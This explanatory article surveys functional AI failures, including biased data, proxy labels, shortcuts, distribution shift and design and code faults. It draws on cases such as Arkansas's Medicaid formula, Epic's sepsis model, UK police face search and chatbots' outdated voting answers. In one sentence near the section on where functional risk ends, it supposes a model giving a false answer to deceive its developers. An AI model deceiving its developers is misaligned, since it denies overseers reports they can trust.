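# Functional risks from AI: how biased data, faulty algorithms, design defects and hardware faults cause harm

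## What is a functional risk, and how are these risks classified?

A functional risk is the risk that an artificial intelligence (AI) system unintentionally causes harm by failing at its task, or by doing it worse for some people than for others. The system may be a chatbot, a car's pedestrian detector or a formula that sets welfare payments. In Michigan, an automated system, MIDAS, falsely flagged more than 20,000 unemployment benefit claims as fraud. One claimant, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) open *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* with this case. They argue that critics of AI often worry about what happens if a product works too well and skip the question of whether it works at all.

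Most of these systems contain a model: a mathematical function that turns an input (a photograph, a patient's record, a sentence) into an output (a name, a risk score, the next word). What the model does depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function, of which a large model has billions. Nobody sets them by hand. Developers collect training data, the examples from which the model is to learn, and run a program that adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit the examples. If the examples have inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, the program looks for parameters $\theta$ that make this average small:

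$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with those parameters, $n$ is the number of examples, and $L$ is the penalty the developers choose for a wrong answer. Deployment is the release of the model into real use, where it receives inputs that were not in the training data. A language model is a model of text, and its basic training makes it good at predicting which piece comes next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its answers by predicting one piece after another.

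This procedure is designed only to make the average penalty on past examples small. People then rely on the model for something else, such as correctly diagnosing a future patient in a different hospital. Functional risk comes from the difference between what the procedure optimizes and what people need from the model.

### From fault to harm

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect in the system, an error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that people can see from outside. A failure may then cause harm.

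A case from Arkansas, described in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), shows how a fault leads to an error, a failure and then harm. The state paid for home care for people with disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes, and it introduced an algorithm that set each person's hours of care from their answers to a health questionnaire. The fault was in how the software handled major conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. The error was the wrong value the program calculated for the needs of someone with such a condition, and the failure was the wrong number of hours it then assigned. Many people whose health had not changed since the previous year had their hours cut drastically, and the harm was the care they went without.

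A fault causes no failure until an input triggers it. In Arkansas, the calculation was wrong for just over 19% of the people in the programme and right for the rest. A failure may also cause no harm if someone notices it in time. People in Arkansas complained for a long while, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. At a rate of 19%, a random sample of ten cases has a chance of $1 - 0.81^{10}$, or about 88%, of containing at least one wrong calculation. But a sample helps only if the checker knows the right answers, because a wrong number of hours looks much like a right one.

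The Arkansas case also shows that even a simple system can cause harm. Raji and colleagues note that some of the systems governments use to allocate benefits involve no machine learning, yet bugs and bad data have plagued many of these.

### Systematic failures, random failures and systems that were never good enough

Safety engineers classified machine failures long before AI became a concern, and two of their distinctions also apply to AI. One comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, which separates random hardware failures from systematic ones. A random hardware failure results from physical wear, a manufacturing flaw or radiation. Engineers can't predict when a particular chip will fail, but they can estimate the failure rate across many chips and plan for it. For example, if a machine has two parts that each have a one-in-a-thousand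 chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail that year is one in a million.

A systematic failure has a cause built into the system and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Adding a duplicate system does not prevent it. For example, a second copy of the Arkansas program would have given the same person the same wrong number of hours. Preventing the failure requires changing the design, the code or the data.

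Failures that originate in software or training data are systematic, including the failures of learned models. This is a little less obvious with chatbots, because most of them choose each word partly at random and so can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. But the tendency to get that question wrong is in the model's parameters, which are the same in every copy.

Makers of automated cars also needed to distinguish malfunctions from functional insufficiencies, which are the subject of ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles. In a malfunction, something departs from what the engineers built, as when a camera fails or a program crashes. In a functional insufficiency, every part works as built, but the system is still not good enough for the situation. A detector with a clean lens and sound code may not recognise a pedestrian in an unusual pose or a pale truck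 against a bright sky. Raji and colleagues mention two fatal crashes in which an Uber test vehicle did not detect a pedestrian and a Tesla did not detect a truck. A car may also lack safeguards to compensate for a detector's known limits, and US accident investigators named missing safeguards among the probable causes, for instance the lack of a warning when the driver's hands were off the wheel.

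Insufficiency is probably the more typical problem in learned models, and it is hard to deal with. In ordinary software, a programmer can compare the code with a specification and find the line that departs from it. But nobody can write a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like, which is why developers turned to machine learning. So when a detector misses a pedestrian, there may be no faulty line of code and no document that the output contradicts.

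### How researchers classify the failures

Raji and colleagues consider three definitions of a system that "works" when there is no complete specification, and find problems with all three. "Fit for its intended use" fails when the intended use is impossible. "Lives up to the vendor's claims" is too weak, because the vendor may have chosen specifications that do not solve the customer's problem. "Meets the expectations of everyone concerned" is too broad, because it includes most of AI ethics. They therefore start from failures. From a public repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, they kept 283 cases, dated 2012 to 2021, in which the technology itself had failed, then tagged the causes and regrouped them into four classes.

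Some AI systems fail because their task is impossible. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software meant to infer from a person's face whether that person was a criminal. Faces have no plausible connection to criminality, apart from the biases in who gets labelled a criminal. Raji and colleagues also consider much predictive policing impossible in practice, because accurate data on when and where crimes occur does not exist.

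Engineering failures arise while people build the system. For example, Idaho set out in 2011 to calculate limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. After sudden cuts, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for the formula. The state called it a trade secret, but a court ordered its release. The state turned out to have discarded two-thirds of its historical records because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense, and to have built the formula on the rest.

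Other failures, called post-deployment failures, appear only when a system that seemed sound is put into use. For example, Google's search engine used a language model that handled negation poorly, so a user who asked what to do during a seizure got a list drawn from advice on what not to do.

Communication failures concern what sellers tell buyers. In 2018 the ACLU ran Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, on members of the US Congress at its default setting, and it falsely matched 28 of them with people in a mugshot database. Amazon replied that police should require a confidence level of 95% or 99%. But its promotional material had used 80% or 85%, and the advice to use a higher level was in manuals that users did not read.

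The classes overlap, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge. IBM's attempt to support cancer treatment with its Watson system suffered from both unsuitable data and exaggerated marketing. The sample also stops in 2021, before ChatGPT, so it contains few examples of the fluent but false answers that now worry most chatbot users.

Broader surveys of AI risk give functional failures a smaller place. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups risks mainly into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its "malfunctions" category includes both unreliable behaviour and loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. The term is therefore broader than in car engineering, because it covers loss of control as well as functional insufficiencies, and loss of control has little to do with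 a system doing its job badly.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from the published literature, classifies risks by cause and by subject. The causal scheme records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether on purpose or not, and whether before or after deployment. Most functional risks fall into the same category, unintended harm by an AI system after deployment, so the causal scheme doesn't show where the fault was. The subject scheme sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its definitions. Four of the subdomains are largely functional: false or misleading information, unfair discrimination, unequal performance across groups, and lack of capability or robustness. They fall under three domains because the scheme groups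 risks mainly by subject, not by fault.

Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies AI harms by how deployment leads to them and identifies six mechanisms. Three involve intent: systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on systems. The unintended ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works but does damage in the setting where it is used.

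Two classifications can put the same case in different categories because they answer different questions. One such case is a British visa investigation that used voice recognition to find people who had sat an English test for someone else. The software marked 97% of the tests as suspicious. Raji and colleagues classify this as a design failure because the system did so little to protect the innocent. Hoffmann classifies it under human oversight because reviewers declared more than half of the tests invalid despite that absurd figure. Both are right, but a developer who wants to prevent the next case needs the first description, while a ministry that has already bought the software needs the second.

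### How common and how serious these failures are

Hoffmann also examined a random sample of 200 entries from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 reported harms and near misses. Of these, 89 involved AI failures, more than any other mechanism. Entries could have more than one mechanism, and some of the 89 did. Allowing for sampling error alone, the share in the full database is between about 38% and 51%.

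The larger uncertainty is whether the database is representative of AI harms. Hoffmann warns that it depends on journalists and so overrepresents whatever grabs attention or fits a current debate. Less visible harms are the most likely to be missed. A deepfake of a celebrity makes the news, while a scoring formula that is slightly wrong about thousands of people may never do so. The number of entries also doesn't measure the number of victims, since one entry can cover many related events, and a case the size of Michigan's could count the same as a single bad chatbot answer. The count supports the claim that functional failures are a large part of the AI harm that reaches the press, but it can't show how often they occur.

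Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability. This conclusion is based on examples of harm from simple, single-purpose systems, not a calculated correlation. The examples show that weak systems can do serious damage, but not how the risk changes as systems improve.

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from each of the 24 MIT subdomains would be by 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). False or misleading information ranked fifth, with a mean score of 3.44. The experts estimated a 12.8% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, if governments and companies took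 no further measures. Discrimination, unequal performance and lack of robustness all ranked outside the top five. Overreliance on AI, through which many failures cause harm, ranked only 20th for severity but eighth when the experts picked their greatest concerns.

The ranking is less certain than it looks. Only a twentieth of a point separates first place from fifth. Participants rated only the subjects they knew, and just 71 of them listed false information among theirs. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record do. One participant questioned which baseline to use, giving the example of eGFR, a formula that estimates how well a patient's kidneys work. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups, whose members then miss out on transplants, and some die. If the realistic alternative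 is an expensive blood test that their insurance will not cover, it is unclear whether to attribute all of those deaths to the formula or only those beyond the number expected under that alternative.

Functional failures lead Hoffmann's count, while weapons and dangerous capabilities lead the experts' list. These rankings don't contradict each other, because Hoffmann counted events that had happened and been reported, while the experts also considered catastrophes that have no precedent.

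### Where functional risk ends

The definition excludes misuse, because the system does what its user wants. For example, when members of the forum 4chan used a voice generator to make celebrities appear to say hateful things, the generator worked well. The definition also excludes attacks, because someone is trying to make the system fail and the remedy is security. Raji and colleagues do count attacks as post-deployment failures, which is reasonable, since an attacked system does fail.

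Integration harm is harder to separate from functional failure. A useful test is whether the system does what people rely on it to do. Starbucks used an algorithm that scheduled staff to match the expected number of customers, and workers ended up with irregular hours and incomes, often at short notice. This was not a functional failure, because the algorithm did its task, which took no account of the workers. A face recognition search with an unsuitable photograph is a functional failure. Las Vegas police used such photographs in almost half of their searches in one year. They were careless rather than intending harm, and the matches they relied on were more likely to be wrong.

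The last distinction is between functional risks and the risks from AI systems that pursue their own goals. A model that gives a false answer because it learned a wrong pattern has failed at its task. If it gives the same answer to deceive its developers, the problem is control, and better accuracy would not fix it. An observer who sees only the answer may be unable to tell which happened.

### Five places where a fault can enter

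To find and remove faults, it is most practical to classify them by the step in building the system where they arise. Most of these steps appear in the training formula above. The examples may be bad, training may fit the parameters to the wrong pattern, and people may choose the wrong target or penalty. A programmer may also make a mistake in the code, or a chip may compute it incorrectly.

| Where the fault enters | What is wrong | Example | Likeliest way to detect it |
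|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Records are missing, false or unrepresentative | Idaho's formula, built on the third of the records that survived | Check records against their origin; compare results between groups |
| Learning | The model has picked up a pattern that does not hold in use | Google's search model and the seizure advice | Test on new and reworded inputs, including negations |
| Design | People chose an unsuitable target, threshold or safeguard | A Nest smoke alarm that users could turn off with a wave, and that, as the company's tests showed, an unintended movement could turn off too | Review hazards before building; try the product with real users |
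| Code | The program departs from what its designers meant | Arkansas's handling of diabetes and cerebral palsy | Recalculate sample cases independently; inspect the code |
| Hardware | A chip computes a wrong result | A worn processor that multiplies two numbers wrongly and raises no alarm | Repeat the calculation on another chip and compare |

An impossible task counts as a design fault because someone chose a target that could never be inferred from the data. Exaggerated marketing has no row in the table because it adds no defect to the system. It leads people to rely on the system for things it cannot do, which gives existing defects more chances to hurt someone.

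Real cases often belong in several rows. Idaho's case involved both bad data and a design fault, because the appeals process could not correct the results. According to one account, the officials who heard the appeals felt that questioning the algorithm's figures was "beyond my authority and my expertise". Cleaner records would have improved the formula, but people with wrong results would still have had no effective way to appeal.

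## How does incomplete or skewed data lead to wrong outputs?

A model tends to reproduce the gaps and distortions in its training examples. Data bias is a consistent difference between the data a system learns from and the world or quantity the data should represent. A scale that reads two kilograms low for every patient, for example, produces data bias. Careless typing that makes some patients' weights too high and others too low does not, because over many records such errors largely cancel out.

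Data can become biased in several ways. It may leave out some people or situations, or an instrument may measure them badly. The label, which is the answer treated as correct for each training example, may stand for the wrong thing or exist only for some people. A cue may match the label only by coincidence. The world may also change after the developers collect the data.

### How a good average hides a bad result

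Training reduces a model's average error across all its examples, so each group influences the model in proportion to its share of them. Suppose a model serves 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 belong to a minority. It is right for 98% of the majority and 70% of the minority, so it makes 180 errors among the 9,000 people in the majority and 300 among the 1,000 in the minority. Overall accuracy is 95.2%, and a buyer who sees only that figure has no reason to suspect that the minority's error rate is 30%, fifteen times that of the majority.

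Training can even favour a model that does worse on a minority group. If the minority makes up 10% of the data and no setting of the parameters suits both groups, a change that cuts the majority's error rate by one percentage point improves the average as long as it raises the minority's by less than nine. If the minority is missing from the data altogether, their errors don't affect the average. Similarly, training a pedestrian detector only on daytime film does not penalise the errors it would make at night.

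The obvious check is to measure accuracy separately for each group, but this requires enough people from each group in the test. If a group has only 20 people, a true error rate of 30% could easily be measured as anywhere from 10% to 50%.

Developers often respond to poor results by collecting more data, which reduces random error but leaves a consistent one as it was. Suppose they estimate a group's average need for care from $n$ records, where every record is too low by the same amount $b$ and also has a random error of typical size $\sigma$. The expected squared error of the estimate is

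$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If the true average is 10 units but the records average 7, and $\sigma$ is 5, the typical random error is half a unit with 100 records and a twentieth of a unit with 10,000. The three-unit gap is the same in both cases, so the larger sample only makes the wrong figure look more certain. Extra records help if they are of a different kind, for instance if they come from the missing group or have better labels.

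### When the label stands for the wrong thing

A label can be wrong because someone measured the right quantity badly. For example, some versions of eGFR, a formula for estimating kidney function, give overestimates, and a model trained on those results would learn the same error. Other labels accurately measure a proxy, a substitute that developers often use because the quantity that matters is not in the records.

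The best-known case comes from American health systems, which use commercial algorithms to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. Ideally, these algorithms would predict how much care a patient will need. Health systems record costs but don't record need as a single number, so developers commonly train the algorithms to predict future costs instead. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used algorithm of this type and compared Black and White patients with the same risk score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness, which showed that the score did not accurately measure need.

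The bias arose because unequal access to care leads health systems to spend less on Black patients than on White patients who are just as ill. An algorithm that predicts spending correctly therefore ranks a Black patient below an equally sick White one. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

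*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023) uses this case to show that an algorithm can widen disparities even when race is left out of its inputs, because the difference is already in the label. An ordinary accuracy test would also have missed the problem, since the model was good at predicting what its developers had chosen as the target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity.

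Whether this is a data fault or a design fault is debatable. The unequal spending was in the data, but people chose spending as the target, and *Representational Veracity* emphasizes that choice. The target also had to change, since more spending records would have repeated the same pattern. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) describes as much fairer and more accurate. The same article notes that the 2019 findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The 46.5% figure is therefore specific to that centre, but the mechanism will operate wherever spending on equally sick people differs between groups.

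### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Sometimes the labels in training data are accurate but exist only for some people. A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and a hospital learns that a patient has a disease only if a doctor looks for it. A model trained on such records estimates how common the outcome is among people who were checked, or how often it is detected, rather than how often it occurs overall.

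Suppose that 20% of the people in each of two groups have a disease, and that doctors diagnose 80% of the sick in one group but only 50% in the other. The records then show rates of 16% and 10%. A model trained on these records will give the second group lower risk scores, although both groups are equally ill. Testing the model against the same records will not reveal the error, because undiagnosed patients are counted as healthy there too. If doctors use the scores to decide whom to examine, they will examine people in the second group even less often, and the next set of records will be more skewed. This creates a feedback loop, in which the model's outputs change the data used to train later models.

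### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If a shortcut reduces the penalty as much as a real sign of disease does, training does not favor the real sign.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were statistically significant predictors. These are signs that a person uses a lot of health care, and are not relevant to predicting a stroke. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has few such entries in their medical record, so the model may be less accurate for that patient.

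Images contain many more accidental cues than a list of diagnoses. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, using a portable machine that leaves a small mark in the corner of the picture. A model trained there to find pneumonia can do well by detecting the mark. It will also do well when tested on other pictures from the same hospital, where the mark is still associated with severe illness. The unchanged model will fail at a hospital whose machines leave no mark or leave it on every picture.

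*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026), a research review, reports that the features models learn from medical images can strongly encode demographic information even when developers do not supply it. Deleting race and sex from the inputs therefore does not remove all information about them, though the finding does not prove that a model uses that information in its diagnoses.

### One model, several data problems

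Epic Systems' sepsis prediction model shows how these problems combine. The company, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of treatment delay to a 4% increase in mortality.

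*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study by University of Michigan researchers, independently tested Epic's model on 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model reached 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised frequent false alarms, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

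Part of the dispute was about the label, meaning which cases counted as sepsis. Epic had defined sepsis by the codes hospitals use to bill for treatment. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone were an imprecise definition of sepsis, and not the clinically meaningful one. Both sides' figures could therefore be correct, but only the researchers' figures measured how well the tool predicted sepsis in the sense that matters to doctors.

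The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so this predictor can raise a patient's score without giving the doctor new information. A third problem was that the model's performance varied widely in outside tests. Its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

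This last problem is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which people use it. The joint probability $p(x, y)$ of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ changes. Since $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, the change can be in the inputs, $p(x)$, as when a hospital treats older patients, or in the correct answer for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$, as when doctors redefine the disease.

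Epic released a second version in 2022. It learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems while the old version ran silently in the background. The new model's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better at every site.

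The hospitals still needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait until 37. Michigan would catch fewer cases if it used Emory's threshold. False alarms also remained common, largely because sepsis is rare. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged visits did not involve sepsis. Of every 1,000 visits in the Emory analysis, about 35 involved sepsis, and the model caught 21 of them. It also wrongly flagged about 58 of the other 965 (6%).

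The better label may still miss cases that nobody suspected, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. The test also left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Hospitals have been slow to replace the first version of the model. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

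### Medical images and diagnosis today

Newer medical models still perform differently across patient groups. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* reports that studies of chest X-ray models repeatedly found that the models miss disease more often in some groups than in others. In some evaluations, the differences were larger for people in two disadvantaged groups at once, such as Black women. Audits of the public image collections used in much of this research also found wrong labels and an uneven mix of patients.

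Some recent models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, so developers no longer need to have each image labelled by hand. But those reports omit anything the radiologists overlooked. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) warns that such models may amplify biases in the data, even where their average accuracy matches that of radiologists.

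The problem is also hard to measure. Researchers who study skin images often sort patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale that was not designed as a general measure of skin colour. Comparisons have raised doubts about whether it is valid for this purpose and whether repeated ratings agree. If raters put many people in the wrong category, a real difference between groups will look smaller than it is.

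*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published diagnostic cases, each in eight versions that differed in the patient's stated race and sex, and collected 123,552 answers. Every group had the same underlying cases, so harder cases could not explain a difference in accuracy. Black patients accounted for four of the ten instances in which one racial group got significantly less accurate diagnoses. With four groups, chance would give any one of them about two or three, so this count is weak evidence that Black patients fare worst. The researchers found no significant differences when they asked the models to reason step by step, so the result also depended on the wording of the request. Such results may come more from associations between groups and diseases, a form of stereotyping,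 than from a lack of pictures.

### Police face search in the United Kingdom

British police can compare a picture of an unknown person, such as a security camera image, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software gives each photograph a similarity score and returns those above a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software, made by Cognitec, with pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs.

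The testers chose the database so that Asian, Black and White women and men were present in equal numbers. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's own photograph was in the database, and without a threshold the software ranked it first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any photograph above the threshold was a false match. How often this happened depended on the threshold and on the person in the picture:

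| Threshold | Right person found | Searches with a false match, everyone | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate averaged 2.7% but was almost 10% for Black women. The estimate for Black women is based on only 60 women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate for pictures of this type could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. Even 5% would be far above the rate for White women. Asian men (5.3%) and Asian women (3.0%) also had higher rates than White people.

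A threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches but also lost 8% of the correct ones. At that setting, the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the White volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. The Home Office says the setting police used finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's figures, only thresholds of about 0.80 or below reach that rate, and at those thresholds false matches differ greatly between groups.

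The people at risk are those in the database, whom the police may wrongly treat as suspects. The National Physical Laboratory points out that the mix of people the police search for can affect who gets wrongly listed more than the software's bias does. When it recalculated the results at a threshold of 0.70 for a mix based on arrest numbers, White men became the largest group among the top-ranked false matches, at 29%. But they made up 69% of the arrests, while Black women made up 1% of the arrests and 9% of these false matches.

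The test does not show what caused the fault. The database was balanced, so the software did not return more Black women because there were more of them to find. Cognitec's training photographs could have included too few Black faces, but a general shortage does not fit the low rate for Black men at the 0.80 threshold. The test pictures were mostly clear and well posed. Security footage is often worse, and the laboratory says the threshold may need adjusting for it.

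The Home Office responded that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match, and that it had bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* adds that the police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was available, and that Cognitec says its upgrades have greatly reduced the bias. But technical remedies may not be enough. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed that forces had successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

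### Answers that used to be true

Data that was accurate when developers collected it can also be wrong by the time someone relies on it. American voting rules are a hard case because they differ between states and often change between elections.

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put common voter questions to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. NPR reported in November that Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some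 safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web.

The figure of 13.9% combines old information with other errors, including any that the systems invented. A smaller test from June 2026, reported in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), separates them better. Six chatbot models with web search switched on were each asked 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, and 16% were correct at the core but incomplete or unclear. Another 6% were outdated, presenting an earlier election's dates or the old version of a recently changed law as current. A further 6% were wrong in some other way, such as inventing a requirement or stating a conditional rule as certain. Invention therefore accounts for at most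 about half of the wrong answers in this test, and probably less.

Many of the outdated answers can be traced to a specific change in voting rules. A 2025 court ruling barred Pennsylvania from disqualifying a mail-in ballot solely because the date on its envelope is missing or incorrect, but every model gave the old rule in English or Spanish. Minnesota used to require an absentee ballot's witness to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Since 2024 any adult US citizen can be the witness, but models often cited the old requirement. Arizona voters have five calendar days after the 2026 election to resolve a problem with their signature, but all models except Gemini gave the previous limit of five business days.

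Comparing errors across models helps to locate their cause. In Arizona, accuracy was similarly mediocre for all six models, which de la Fuente and colleagues attribute to a shortage of current, easily found information. In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%. All the models could search the same web, so the difference in Ohio probably came from the models themselves.

Some errors occurred even though the right information was available. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked about this rule directly, the models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. In 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, they mentioned the digits nine times and explained the signature alternative in only four of those.

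Answers in Spanish were worse, mostly because they omitted details, and only 55% were accurate and complete. Gardner found that 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A shortage of Spanish sources may contribute, since only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish. But de la Fuente and colleagues think the models mostly had the information and left it out, so they do not expect the gap to close by itself as models improve.

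A model's parameters do not change after training, so the practical remedy for old information is to supply current information with each question. Searching the web helps, since answers that cited no source were complete only a third of the time. But a search can also find a page that election officials forgot to take down. In October 2026, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to voting information from the organisation Democracy Works. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), Democracy Works compiles this information with state and local officials and monitors changes throughout the election period. This should reduce the number of outdated answers. It is less certain to help in cases like Utah's, where the models could find the rule but omitted the part the voter needed.

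## How do algorithms reinforce stereotypes?

A stereotype is a generalisation about a group that people apply to its individual members, such as the idea that a nurse must be a woman. An algorithm can reinforce a stereotype in three steps. First, a model learns an association between a group and a trait from text or images. Its outputs may then show that association more strongly than the training data did, which researchers call bias amplification. Finally, people see those outputs and act on them, which can change their beliefs and the data that later models learn from. Collecting more data from a neglected group is the usual remedy for an unrepresentative sample, but it may not help here, because a model can learn a stereotype from text that mentions the group millions of times.

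### How word associations become distances

*Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* reports that words for women appear more often near words about nursing, and words for men near words about doctors. Children's books and television shows contain many of the same patterns.

Suppose a program counts how often certain words appear near "care" and near "operate". It finds "nurse" near "care" 8 times and near "operate" twice, so it represents "nurse" by the vector (8, 2). In the same way, "she" becomes (6, 4) and "he" becomes (3, 7). If each vector is drawn as an arrow, words with similar neighbours point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

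$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. "Nurse" scores 0.94 with "she" and 0.61 with "he". "Nurse" and "she" can score high even if they never appeared in the same sentence, because it is enough for them to appear near the same other words.

A language model learns its vectors by predicting words instead of counting them, and each vector has hundreds or thousands of numbers. But words that people use in similar contexts still tend to get similar vectors. Researchers can measure the resulting stereotypes with the Word Embedding Association Test, which *Bias in AI systems* describes. For each name $w$, the test compares its average similarity to a set $A$ of career words with its average similarity to a set $B$ of family words:

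$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

If men's names score higher than women's, the vectors contain the stereotype.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) measured the association between gender and age in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. It used the model's vectors to place 3,495 occupations and other social categories on a female–male scale and a young–old scale. Categories closer to the male end also tended to be closer to the old end, with a correlation of 0.87. Yet the US census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. Women also looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, so the distortion was already present in the kind of material from which models learn.

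### How a model exaggerates a pattern

Suppose two-thirds of the cooking pictures in a training set show women, and a model must label the cook's gender in similar new pictures that give no clue to it. The model would be right in $(2/3)^2+(1/3)^2$, or 56%, of cases if it answered "woman" at random two-thirds of the time, and in 67% if it always answered "woman". Training that rewards only accuracy therefore favours the constant answer, and a two-thirds majority in the data becomes 100% of the outputs.

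In practice, a model can tell in some pictures. If it answers correctly in a share $k$ of them and says "woman" in the rest, its share of "woman" answers is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}k+(1-k)=1-\tfrac{k}{3}$$

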